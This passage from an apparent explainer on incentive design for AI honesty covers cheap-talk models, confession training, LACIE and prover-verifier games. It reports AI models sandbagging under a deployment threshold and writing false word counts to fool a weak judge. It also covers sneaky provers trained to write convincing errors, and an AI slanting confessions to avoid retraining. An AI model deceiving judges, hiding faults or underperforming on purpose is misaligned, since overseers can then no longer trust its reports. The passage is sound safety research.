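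The strong and weak answers from the threshold example show how this can help. Suppose one AI has a penalty of 0.5, another has a penalty of 10, and both know which answers are strong. Alone, the first would present all answers alike to get them accepted, and the second would undersell. Neither policy is stable when both AIs are present. If the judge is accepting a mixture of strong and weak answers, the second AI gains by pointing out the weak ones. If the judge is rejecting a mixture, the first gains by pointing out the strong ones. The only stable outcome is full separation of strong answers from weak ones.

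Adding a second AI with the same aims, such as another copy of the same model, may not help the judge. With two or more AIs, revealing everything is always one stable outcome, because once one AI does so, the others can't change what the judge learns. But two approval-seeking AIs can also both settle on the policy that gets 60% accepted, which they both prefer to revealing everything.

Collina and colleagues show that competition protects the user, even though no single AI shares the user's aims, if some weighted average of the AIs' aims matches the user's. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each of which wants good treatment but also favours one company's drugs. If every company has an AI, these preferences cancel out. The threshold example also meets the condition, because weighting the AI whose penalty is 0.5 by 17 and the AI whose penalty is 10 by 2 gives an average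 penalty of 1.5, which matches the judge's threshold.

The proof supposes that one AI switches to the policy that is best for the user. In a stable outcome, no AI can gain by switching, so each already does at least as well as it would after the switch. With the right weights, the average of the AIs' aims approximates the user's aims, so the user must also do about as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. If this average differs from the user's aims by at most ε, the user loses at most 2ε. One version of the theorem assumes that an aligned AI could lead the user to the best decision. Another version doesn't need this assumption because the user evaluates all the AIs and then chooses one.

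To test the condition, researchers gave a language model 100 variants of a prompt and compared the resulting ratings with a target. For film ratings by real people, the best weighted combination had about 75% less squared error than the best single variant. A simple average did worse than the best single variant, so the weights matter. The theory requires suitable weights to exist, but nobody has to know them. Such weights are less likely to exist if the AIs share a fault. For example, if every developer trains for approval, every AI is biased towards acceptance, and no weighted average removes that bias.

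In the simulations of the game, which had up to six AIs, moving from one AI to two usually improved the user's outcome significantly. Experiments with people suggest that the benefit of competition has limits. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two senders revealed more information than a single sender did, and the receiver earned more, but the senders still didn't reveal everything.

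Both theories also assume that the judge can absorb everything without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that their results depend on this, because otherwise one sender could bury another's information under useless messages. In Google DeepMind's debate experiments, the critic without a word limit won in a similar way.

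## What does an AI reveal when its way of speaking binds it to nothing?

In cheap talk, an AI is not bound to its usual way of presenting answers. What a Bayesian judge can learn then depends on how far the belief the AI wants the judge to hold is from the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, which is precise enough to show how much a small reward for sounding convincing can damage an otherwise honest scheme.

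### Why only a few levels of confidence survive

In the usual version of the model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and every value is equally likely. The sender sends a message to a receiver, with no penalty for what it says, and the receiver then picks an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action picked and the action it wants. When the sender is an AI and the receiver is a judge, the state is p and the action is the judge's belief v.

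Suppose b is 0.04 and the AI starts by stating p exactly. If the judge believes it, an AI with p = 0.6 gains by stating 0.64. Once the judge learns to subtract 0.04, the AI gains by stating 0.68, and the meaning of every number keeps shifting. A vaguer code can be stable because, if the AI has only a few messages, each covering a range of values, the smallest possible exaggeration may raise the judge's estimate by more than the AI wants.

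Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, divides the states into intervals. The sender in effect reveals only which interval the state is in.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the AI's choice at each boundary. Suppose an interval of length L ends at t, and the next one has length L′. A judge who knows only the interval sets v at its midpoint, which is t − L/2 for the lower interval and t + L′/2 for the upper one. An AI with p exactly at t must be indifferent between the two, so the belief it wants, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

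t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4, and therefore L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

The intervals widen towards the top because the AI wants the judge to believe it more. A modest claim is credible, since an AI with a much better answer would not make it. AIs with a wide range of p make strong claims, so the judge learns less from a strong claim.

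### How a small bonus becomes a bias

The Brier-based scheme, f(v) = 1 − (1 − v)² and g(v) = −v², has no bias, because the AI does best when v equals p. Now add a bonus of kv, which the AI receives whether its answer is right or wrong. A developer could add one without meaning to by mixing a calibration reward with human approval, since approval often rewards confidence. The expected reward becomes

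2pv − v² + kv = (p + k/2)² − (v − p − k/2)².

The first term on the right doesn't contain v, so the AI chooses its presentation only to bring v as close as possible to p + k/2. This is Crawford and Sobel's game with b = k/2, so N levels of confidence are possible only if kN(N − 1) < 1.

The table applies this to several bonuses, assuming all values of p are equally likely. The last column shows the average squared difference between v and p.

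| Bonus k | Most levels possible | Cuts between levels | Judge's beliefs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.14, 0.26, 0.42, 0.63, 0.87 | 0.003 |
| 0.08 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.67 | 0.026 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.083 |

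At k = 0.08, a right answer that the judge fully believes earns 1.08 instead of 1. This small change means the judge can no longer distinguish an answer with a 52% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance. When k is 0.5 or more, the judge learns nothing. As a share of the total weight, approval makes up about 7% at k = 0.08 and one third at k = 0.5.

A Bayesian judge's beliefs must average 0.5 here, so at k = 0.08 the AI's bonus averages 0.04 per answer however it speaks. Because its messages are vague, the AI ends up 0.013 per answer worse off than it would be with full honesty. But it can't credibly promise to be honest, because for any single answer it would gain by breaking the promise.

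A penalty for sounding convincing does the same damage in the other direction. If the AI loses 0.08v whether it is right or wrong, the cuts move to 0.49, 0.82 and 0.99, so the judge can no longer tell an answer that has almost no chance of being right from one that has nearly an even chance.

### The same rewards with three kinds of judge

The linear penalty, f(v) = v and g(v) = −v, creates a much stronger conflict of interest, because the AI wants the highest available v if p is above one half and the lowest if p is below. It therefore never uses more than two levels, whatever words it has. If all values of p are equally likely, p averages 0.75 for answers above one half and 0.25 for those below, so the judge believes one of these two values and interprets a claim of complete certainty as 75%.

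The table shows the beliefs that result from four schemes under each assumption about the judge. The numbers in brackets are the beliefs' average squared distance from p. For cheap talk, the table uses the most informative equilibrium.

| Scheme | Credulous judge | Bayesian judge, committed AI | Bayesian judge, cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-based | p (0) | p (0) | p (0) |
| Brier-based plus 0.08v | p + 0.04 (0.002) | p (0) | Four levels (0.013) |
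| Linear penalty | 0 or 1 (0.083) | p (0) | 0.25 or 0.75 (0.021) |
| Convincingness only | 1 (0.333) | Depends on policy (0 to 0.083) | 0.5 (0.083) |

If the AI commits to a policy, the bonus is harmless because it adds the same average amount to every policy. Without commitment, a judge's scepticism can help or hurt. Under the linear penalty, a credulous judge has the same average error as someone who ignores the AI and always assigns 0.5, and a Bayesian judge does much better. With the small bonus, the Bayesian judge does worse than the credulous one. The credulous judge would be 4 percentage points too trusting, but the precise code becomes unusable because the Bayesian judge won't accept those 4 points.

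*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) recounts a similar result about delegation. Wouter Dessein showed that a decision-maker prefers listening to cheap talk over delegating the decision to the informed party only if their interests conflict enough. A credulous judge in effect delegates the choice of v.

### Babbling and the meaning of words

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, because the AI gains nothing from making its tone informative if the judge ignores it, and the judge gains nothing from attending to an uninformative tone. This equilibrium exists even under the Brier-based scheme with no bonus, so a good reward makes honest communication possible but doesn't guarantee it.

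Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the sender learns the state. This gives them a reason to coordinate on it, but the theory doesn't explain how they would.

The theory also doesn't determine which words signal doubt. "I'm certain" could mark the lowest interval and "I'm guessing" the highest, provided the judge understood the code. Kartik points out that this makes exaggeration hard to explain with cheap talk alone, because a speaker can't overstate anything with a word that has no fixed meaning.

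Language models learn from human writing, so they start out using words with roughly their ordinary meanings, and a reversed code seems unlikely. But a reward based only on the judge's belief does nothing to preserve those meanings. If a developer trains the judge alongside the AI, the two could drift towards a code that works between them and misleads everyone else.

### What happens when exaggeration has a cost

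Kartik gives the sender a reason to keep its claims close to the truth by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between what it claims and what it knows. The penalty might come from audits, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. A developer can create one by also scoring the AI's stated confidence against the answer key. Under a Brier score, for example, stating x instead of its actual confidence p lowers the AI's expected reward by (x − p)².

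Suppose a developer keeps the bonus of 0.08v but adds a Brier score on the stated number, with a weight of 0.2. In the equilibrium given by Kartik's formulas, an AI with p = 0.6 claims about 0.8, and the judge, expecting exaggeration, correctly interprets this as 0.6. If that AI honestly stated 0.6, it would do worse, because the judge would interpret the claim as about 0.41. Claims can't exceed 1, so every AI with p above about 0.79 claims complete certainty.

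This is a large improvement for a Bayesian judge, who now learns p exactly across most of its range instead of only which of four intervals it is in. But anyone who takes the AI literally is about 20 percentage points too confident for much of that range. Kartik shows that a heavier penalty for lying brings claims closer to the truth, while a very small one leaves most senders making extreme claims that the receiver can't tell apart.

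Credulous readers can also act as a lying cost. Kartik shows that if a share q of readers takes the AI literally, the effect is like a cost of weight q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest when the AI claims what it wants those readers to believe, rather than the truth. With one reader in six credulous, the weight is 0.2. The AI doesn't want even credulous readers to believe more than p + b, so it has a reason to limit its exaggeration. Sceptical readers can learn more as a result, at the credulous readers' expense.

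An AI can only compare its claims with its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, studies senders whose penalty for a report depends on a private reference point, such as an internal score. Even a small penalty permits an equilibrium close to full revelation, though the sender must exaggerate heavily to reach it. A stronger penalty pulls reports towards the reference point, including its errors. Penalizing an AI for departing from its own estimate therefore helps less if that estimate is poor.

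### People and learning programs say more than they should

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the theory on people. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The bias ranged from 0.5, where full honesty is an equilibrium, to 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when the bias was larger.

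But senders still revealed something when the theory predicts they should reveal nothing. At the largest bias, the true number should have averaged 5 when the message was "5", but it averaged 3.25. In 44% of these cases the true number was 1. Senders exaggerated more often when the number was low, so a receiver could still learn from the message. The results showed no clear trend over 31 rounds. Cai and Wang attribute much of this to differences in sophistication, with some senders telling the truth and others naming the action they wanted.

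*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a similar pattern across 25 years of experiments. People rarely use intervals and tend instead to add an amount to the true number. A sender should do this with a credulous receiver, but it isn't an equilibrium with a Bayesian one, who can subtract the amount.

Experience or competition may eventually remove this extra information. In an experiment reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private aims advised one receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. The earlier results, in which a second AI forces the first to reveal more, assume that both commit to their policies. This experiment suggests those results may not carry over to cheap talk.

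A trained AI has far more practice than 31 rounds. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan simulated the game with reinforcement learning on both sides. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reports that the simulated learners communicated a substantial amount, and others report that they communicated less as the bias grew.

Calvano and colleagues analyse a learning sender facing a receiver who always knows its current policy. The sender keeps updating its estimate of the reward for each message in each state, and favours messages with higher estimates. The receiver never sees when the sender is experimenting, so it doesn't react to each experiment. As a result, the sender learns to play cheap talk instead of finding the best policy under commitment.

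If the two sides want the same thing, the sender reliably learns to communicate, even if its messages carry no information at first. In the main example, every stable outcome achieves at least 98% of the gain available from full honesty. The remaining gain is hard to reach because the sender sometimes experiments at random, so the receiver reacts cautiously, and the sender then exaggerates to compensate.

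Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles if the sender is biased, not even on Crawford and Sobel's intervals. In their simulations, the sender uses the same message for all states above a threshold. Below it, the sender reveals almost everything but keeps switching each state to the message used for the state above, so the code constantly changes. Both sender and receiver do better than in the best equilibrium.

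This result is encouraging only if the judge can keep up with changes in the model's language. A judge who relies on an outdated code will trust the model too much, and human readers probably can't relearn the language after every training update. Freezing the model would at least stop this cycle. The proof also covers only a very simple learning method with one number to communicate, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

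### Language models in the game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the sender's role. In each prompt, they stated the true number, the payoffs and the bias, and asked for one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the last four correspond to the bonuses from 0.02 to 0.24 in the first table.

The models didn't divide the numbers into intervals. They mostly stated the true number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The researchers measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the four positive biases, the average fell from 0.96 to 0.82, while the most informative equilibrium falls from 0.53 to 0.18. Telling the models to maximize their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. (These averages leave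 out Llama 3.3, which often broke the format rules.)

In another condition, the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. For a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed its upper two cuts at 0.180 and 0.512, nearly matching the theory's 0.18 and 0.51. The models may have remembered the formula instead of working it out. When the researchers gave the models an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly named the correct ones, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

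This result doesn't show that language models are honest when honesty puts them at a disadvantage. The receiver was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to each model's messages afterwards. It learned to subtract any constant exaggeration, so a model that stated the number plus the bias led the receiver to the true number. Using intervals would have left the sender worse off, and giving the models the interval count increased their losses in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

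The models also received no training in the game, only a description of the payoffs. They tended to add the bias, which matches the best reply to a credulous judge and would have misled a reader who didn't know about the bias by exactly that amount. The benchmark is better evidence of how models speak before a reward shapes them than of what they would learn from such a reward.

### Rewarding a separate report

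A developer may not be able to remove every bonus for sounding convincing, particularly if users prefer confident answers. It can instead leave the answer's reward alone and ask for a second message with its own reward. If the second message doesn't affect the answer's reward, the AI has no reason to exaggerate there, and the bias in that message is zero.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a "confession" after it answers. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, so a model that cheated on a task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

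OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke its instructions, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to count all responses, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the failures to confess seemed to come from genuine confusion.

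The method doesn't require an answer key, but the judge that grades the confession can make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty can still be the best strategy. Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession with probability h and a false denial with probability d. The model gets more reward on average by confessing whenever h is greater than d. An admission is usually easy to check because the judge knows where to look, so h can be high even if the judge is weak.

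One of their experiments supports this. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and a judge that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

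The argument is weaker for errors that a judge would probably never find. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only once in a thousand cases, but would misunderstand an honest explanation once in twenty. Then the chance that a denial goes undetected (d) is 0.999 and the chance that an honest explanation is understood (h) is 0.95, so the model does better by denying the tampering. It could also confess to a few minor faults to look candid.

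Critics argue that training may teach a model to report the problems a human would notice in its answer, instead of the problems it knows about. The two reports are the same whenever a human can see the problem, so training on those cases can't teach the model which one to give. They differ when a human would miss the problem, but then checking the model's report is as hard as checking its answer. AI safety researchers have studied this problem for years under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

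One reply is that a model can't predict perfectly what its judge will miss, so admitting a fault is often safer than hiding it. Developers can strengthen this incentive by giving the judge more computing time, or by planting opportunities to cheat that an ordinary judge would miss. Because developers know about the planted cases, they can reward a model for reporting faults that people wouldn't have noticed. It isn't known whether this carries over to faults the developers don't know about, and a model that recognizes the planted cases could be honest only in those cases.

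Barak and colleagues tested for sandbagging in a setting where a model had reason to believe that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model's confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training, which may be a warning sign. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. These were borderline cases, and the researchers don't treat them as deliberate concealment. Still, an admission that an answer is wrong is much less useful to a developer than an admission that the model could have answered correctly.

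Separating the rewards also removes the bias only if the AI cares about nothing besides those rewards. An AI that wants to avoid retraining or closer monitoring has a reason to slant its confession no matter how the developer scores it.

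## What happened when language models were trained this way?

In 2024, two groups trained language models with rewards that depend on both the ground truth and a judge's reaction to the whole answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used trivia questions, where a judge who doesn't know the answer must rely mostly on tone. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used school mathematics, where a judge can follow the working. Both groups' models are far weaker than those of 2026, but other researchers have since rerun both methods.

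### Teaching a model to hedge its wrong answers

The trivia method, LACIE, starts with ordinary answers from a small language model, Mistral 7B. The model answered each of 10,000 questions ten times, in a sentence or two that was supposed to reflect its confidence. It also acted as the judge, with instructions to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept an answer only if it sounded confident.

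The judge's own knowledge inevitably affected its decisions, and it accepted most of the answers it had written itself. So the researchers replaced the answer with a placeholder. The judge could then see, for example, that someone was completely sure who wrote *Paradise Lost*, but not which author they had named.

The judge gave each response a probability of acceptance, and anything above the median of 0.66 counted as accepted. The researchers then ranked the outcomes:

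1. Right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. Right and rejected
3. Wrong and accepted

The training data consisted of pairs of responses with different ranks. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Suppose the best outcomes are worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a rejected right answer is worth a, which is between 0 and 1. An AI with a chance p of being right earns p on average by sounding sure and pa + (1 − p) by sounding unsure, so it should sound sure only if p is above 1/(2 − a). The ranking doesn't determine a, but the points in the instructions for a later test with people are equivalent to a = 0.25, which puts the cut-off at about 57%.

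This ranking fails the best-effort condition because it places a rejected wrong answer above a rejected right one. Four outcomes with one tie give five kinds of strict preference, and the researchers used equal numbers of each. About a fifth of the 13,785 training pairs therefore favoured a rejected wrong answer over a rejected right one.

### What the judge and people made of the answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models and their chat versions, which had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows results on 1,000 new trivia questions before and after training. The first column of figures gives the chance that the model judge rated a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

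| Model | Right answer rated above wrong | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% → 74% | 0.8% → 25.3% | 55% → 45% | 59% → 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% → 72% | 13.2% → 35.4% | 49% → 39% | 56% → 61% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53% → 80% | 12.9% → 32.8% | 58% → 46% | 66% → 69% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 63% → 79% | 13.8% → 29.4% | 43% → 37% | 50% → 53% |
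| Llama 3 8B, chat | 59% → 72% | 2.9% → 8.5% | 62% → 57% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 61% → 70% | 2.3% → 4.6% | 74% → 73% | 76% → 76% |

The judge became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on correctness alone also helped in most cases, but LACIE did better by an average of 13 points on the three original models and 12 on the chat versions.

The trained Mistral model hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from a Coolio song, it guessed a Batman film and added that it wasn't sure. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers concede that users may find this tone rude.

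The researchers also tested whether the effect carried over to people. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, accepted or rejected answers that the original and trained Mistral models gave to 100 questions. They discarded cases in which the worker already knew the answer.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
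| Original | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 | 41 of 79 |
| Trained | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 | 54 of 78 |

The workers' acceptance of wrong answers fell by almost half, while their acceptance of right answers barely fell. This is the result we would expect if training made wrong answers less convincing, and it appeared with human judges even though the judge in training was a model. But the sample is tiny, and some of the rejected answers were probably statements like "I don't know", which few people would accept. The workers also had little chance to learn the model's habits, so they were close to credulous judges.

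The set-up could teach the model to make answers unconvincing only by hedging. The model had no incentive to make its errors visible, because the judge couldn't see the answer and so couldn't notice mistakes in it.

### Did the models start failing on purpose?

Overall accuracy fell in all six cases, by 1 to 12 points. For the Llama chat models, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' table shows a small fall from the untrained versions. They write that accuracy rose for these models, but it rose only relative to versions trained on correctness alone.

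Most of the drop in accuracy came from unanswered questions. The original Mistral model had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained one declined and on 62% of the rest. Declining a quarter of all questions therefore accounted for about 8 of the 10 points lost. The trained model was right on 60% of the questions it still answered, close to the original's 62%. The two Llama models without chat training did better than their originals on the questions they still answered, perhaps because the originals had left some of those blank.

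(The starting figure of 0.8% unanswered for Mistral looks too low. Accuracy of 55% on all questions and 59% on answered ones implies that it left about 7% unanswered.)

These figures show little sign of deliberate errors, but the experiment was a weak test for them because the models learned from a fixed set of sincere attempts and never had the chance to discover that an obvious error earned full marks. Models could try out different behaviors in the reinforcement learning experiments of Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, and there several schemes that failed the best-effort condition made accuracy collapse.

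The training did make models timid. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined to answer about a third of the questions, although the original model had answered 47% of those correctly. The ranking encourages such caution, since 47% is below the cut-off for sounding sure whatever the value of a. No training example contained an abstention, so the model seems to have extended the habit of hedging to giving no answer at all. The chat versions of Llama abstained much less and lost less accuracy, which suggests that a model's earlier training strongly affects how far the hedging goes.

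The habit also spread to another kind of question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, another model rated 55% of the Mistral model's answers truthful, up from 27%. Training on correctness alone raised that share to 39%. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%.

### A later comparison with the Brier score

In 2025, *ConfTuner* retrained three newer models with LACIE, using HotpotQA, and compared LACIE with its own method, which applies a Brier score to the stated confidence. The table shows calibration error averaged over five datasets.

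| Model | Untrained | LACIE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

LACIE helped all three models, but modestly. On TruthfulQA, it increased the Llama model's calibration error from 0.38 to 0.44.

The theory predicts a gap like this, because LACIE only sorts answers into accepted and rejected, while a Brier score rewards exact confidence. However, the comparison measures the number a model states, whereas LACIE trains a model to influence a judge who reads the whole response. The researchers were also comparing a rival method with their own, and they included no human judges.

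### A judge that sets the standard first

LACIE's judge stayed fixed, so it could not learn to catch errors. Prover-verifier games train the judge too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game between a powerful, untrusted AI (the prover) and a weaker, trusted judge (the verifier). The prover tries to convince the judge of a particular answer, whether or not it is right. The judge tries to work out the right answer, and can rely on the prover's messages only to the extent that it can check them.

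The game's solutions provably depend on the order of moves. If the prover chooses its strategy first and the judge responds, the game has bad solutions. If the judge chooses first, or both choose at once, the solutions are the desired ones. Bayesian persuasion gives some intuition for this, because there the AI moves first, and an AI that seeks approval can leave the judge with no benefit from reading. A judge who moves first can announce what it will accept as proof, and the AI then has to meet that standard.

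In the original game, the judge had to decide after a single message from the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalizes this game to longer exchanges and to several provers, including two that compete before one judge.

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, adapted the game to written solutions. Their prover is one language model with two roles, which it receives in its prompt. In the helpful role, it should write right solutions that convince the judge. In the sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that convince the judge. They define success by two properties:

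- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are always right, and the judge fully accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the judge gives no credit to any wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

The theorem states that both properties hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium with the judge moving first. It requires that the prover earn more reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more.

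Equilibrium implies soundness because if the judge gave credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would write one that gets credit, and the judge would make an error. The judge moves first and chooses its standard to account for this, so if it can avoid every error, it picks a standard that gives no wrong solution credit. The helpful prover always earns more by being right, and an error-free judge has to give its right solutions full credit.

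For the helpful role, the conditions mean that f(v) is higher than g(w) for every v and w, and that f rises with v. They therefore more than satisfy the best-effort condition, but they don't restrict how g changes with v. The theorem still holds if a wrong answer from the helpful prover earns the same reward however convincing it looks, or even if it earns more by looking more convincing.

The proof also assumes that an error-free judge is possible and that the prover can produce any solution. It is an open question whether a small model or a hurried person could judge without error. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that training may not reach an equilibrium.

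### What each reward pays for a wrong answer

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The most successful, which they call signed relative convincingness, depends on d, the judge's score for a solution minus the average score for a group of solutions to the same problem, written in the same role. If d is above zero, a helpful prover receives d when its solution is right and −d when it is wrong. If d is zero or below, it receives −1 whether the solution is right or wrong.

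Correctness-gated convincingness gives a correct solution the judge's score and an incorrect one a flat −2, which in practice was lower than any score the judge gave. The last reward is the judge's score whether or not the solution is correct, so it rewards only convincingness.

The table shows what a helpful prover earns under each, assuming the group's average score is zero.

| Judge's score | Signed relative, right | Signed relative, wrong | Correctness-gated, right | Correctness-gated, wrong | Score alone, right or wrong |
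|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |

The signed relative reward penalizes very convincing errors, but it penalizes a wrong solution least when it looks slightly better than average. Such a solution loses only 0.1 in the table, while one that looks plainly weak loses 1. For a prover with a chance p of being right, a solution that looks better than average earns (2p − 1)d on average. If p is above one half, the prover does best by looking as convincing as it can. If p is below one half, it does best by looking just good enough to beat the average, so even a prover that knows it is wrong has no reason to make that obvious.

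A prover can't aim this precisely, and the target moves. The solutions in a group can't all be better than average, and those that aren't lose 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the wrong solutions to look better along with the right ones.

This reward also breaks the theorem's first condition, since a right solution that scores below average gets a lower reward than a wrong one that scores slightly above average. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose this reward to put convincingness ahead of correctness, because training went better that way.

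The correctness-gated reward satisfies the theorem's conditions, apart from differences in how the judge's scores are scaled, but it gives a prover no reason to express doubt. The penalty for a wrong solution is the same however the prover presents it. If V is the judge's score and p is the probability that the solution is correct, the expected reward is pV − 2(1 − p), which rises with V whenever p is above zero. A prover that is 5% sure therefore does best by sounding as certain as one that is 95% sure.

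So none of the three rewards teaches an AI to display its errors. Soundness comes from the judge learning to reject them. Whenever the sneaky role finds a wrong solution that the judge accepts, the judge's next round of training includes that solution, marked as wrong. The helpful prover then has to keep its right solutions distinguishable from the errors the judge has learned to catch. In mathematics, the obvious way is to show steps that a weak judge can check.

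A reader who hasn't had that training gets less protection. The same model also plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, so the finished helpful prover has also learned to write convincing errors, and a paragraph in the prompt is enough to make it do so.

### Five rounds of training

The prover and the judge came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the judge's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the judge on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from all the provers so far. They then trained the prover in both roles against that judge, on different problems.

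Within each round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones, but this took longer as the rounds went on. To check that the judge had improved, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack it. A judge with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the initial round, for as long as the attacks lasted. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

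The errors also changed. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. In the problem for one late solution, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gives each person's share as $100 instead of $75.

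The results depended on the size of the judge relative to the prover. When the judge had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced rambling solutions with poor accuracy. When the judge was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak judge can't check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a judge much like itself. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

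Training with the correctness-gated reward went worse. The sneaky prover didn't consistently need longer to fool the judge, possibly because the two roles adopted styles that were easy to tell apart. Rewarding the score alone made the judge somewhat harder to fool, but the researchers found no evidence that it helped people.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

The main human study tested how well 75 paid participants could judge whether solutions were right, with 45 seconds per solution. Kirchner and colleagues showed them a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from the helpful prover at different rounds, from the prover before this training, and from a model trained on correctness alone. They left out four participants who did no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 judgments.

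The correctness-only model, which was trained without a judge, wrote longer solutions as its accuracy rose, and it solved each problem in several ways. Later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. Human accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

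With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than before training, and people judged its solutions about as well as those from before training, so the method preserved legibility but didn't improve it overall. People's average accuracy combines their judgments of right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether the helpful prover's errors became easier to spot.

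The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. The paper reports that people found them harder to judge as training went on, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten participants. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. The finding that rewarding the score alone did not help people comes from the same pilot.

### The price of legibility

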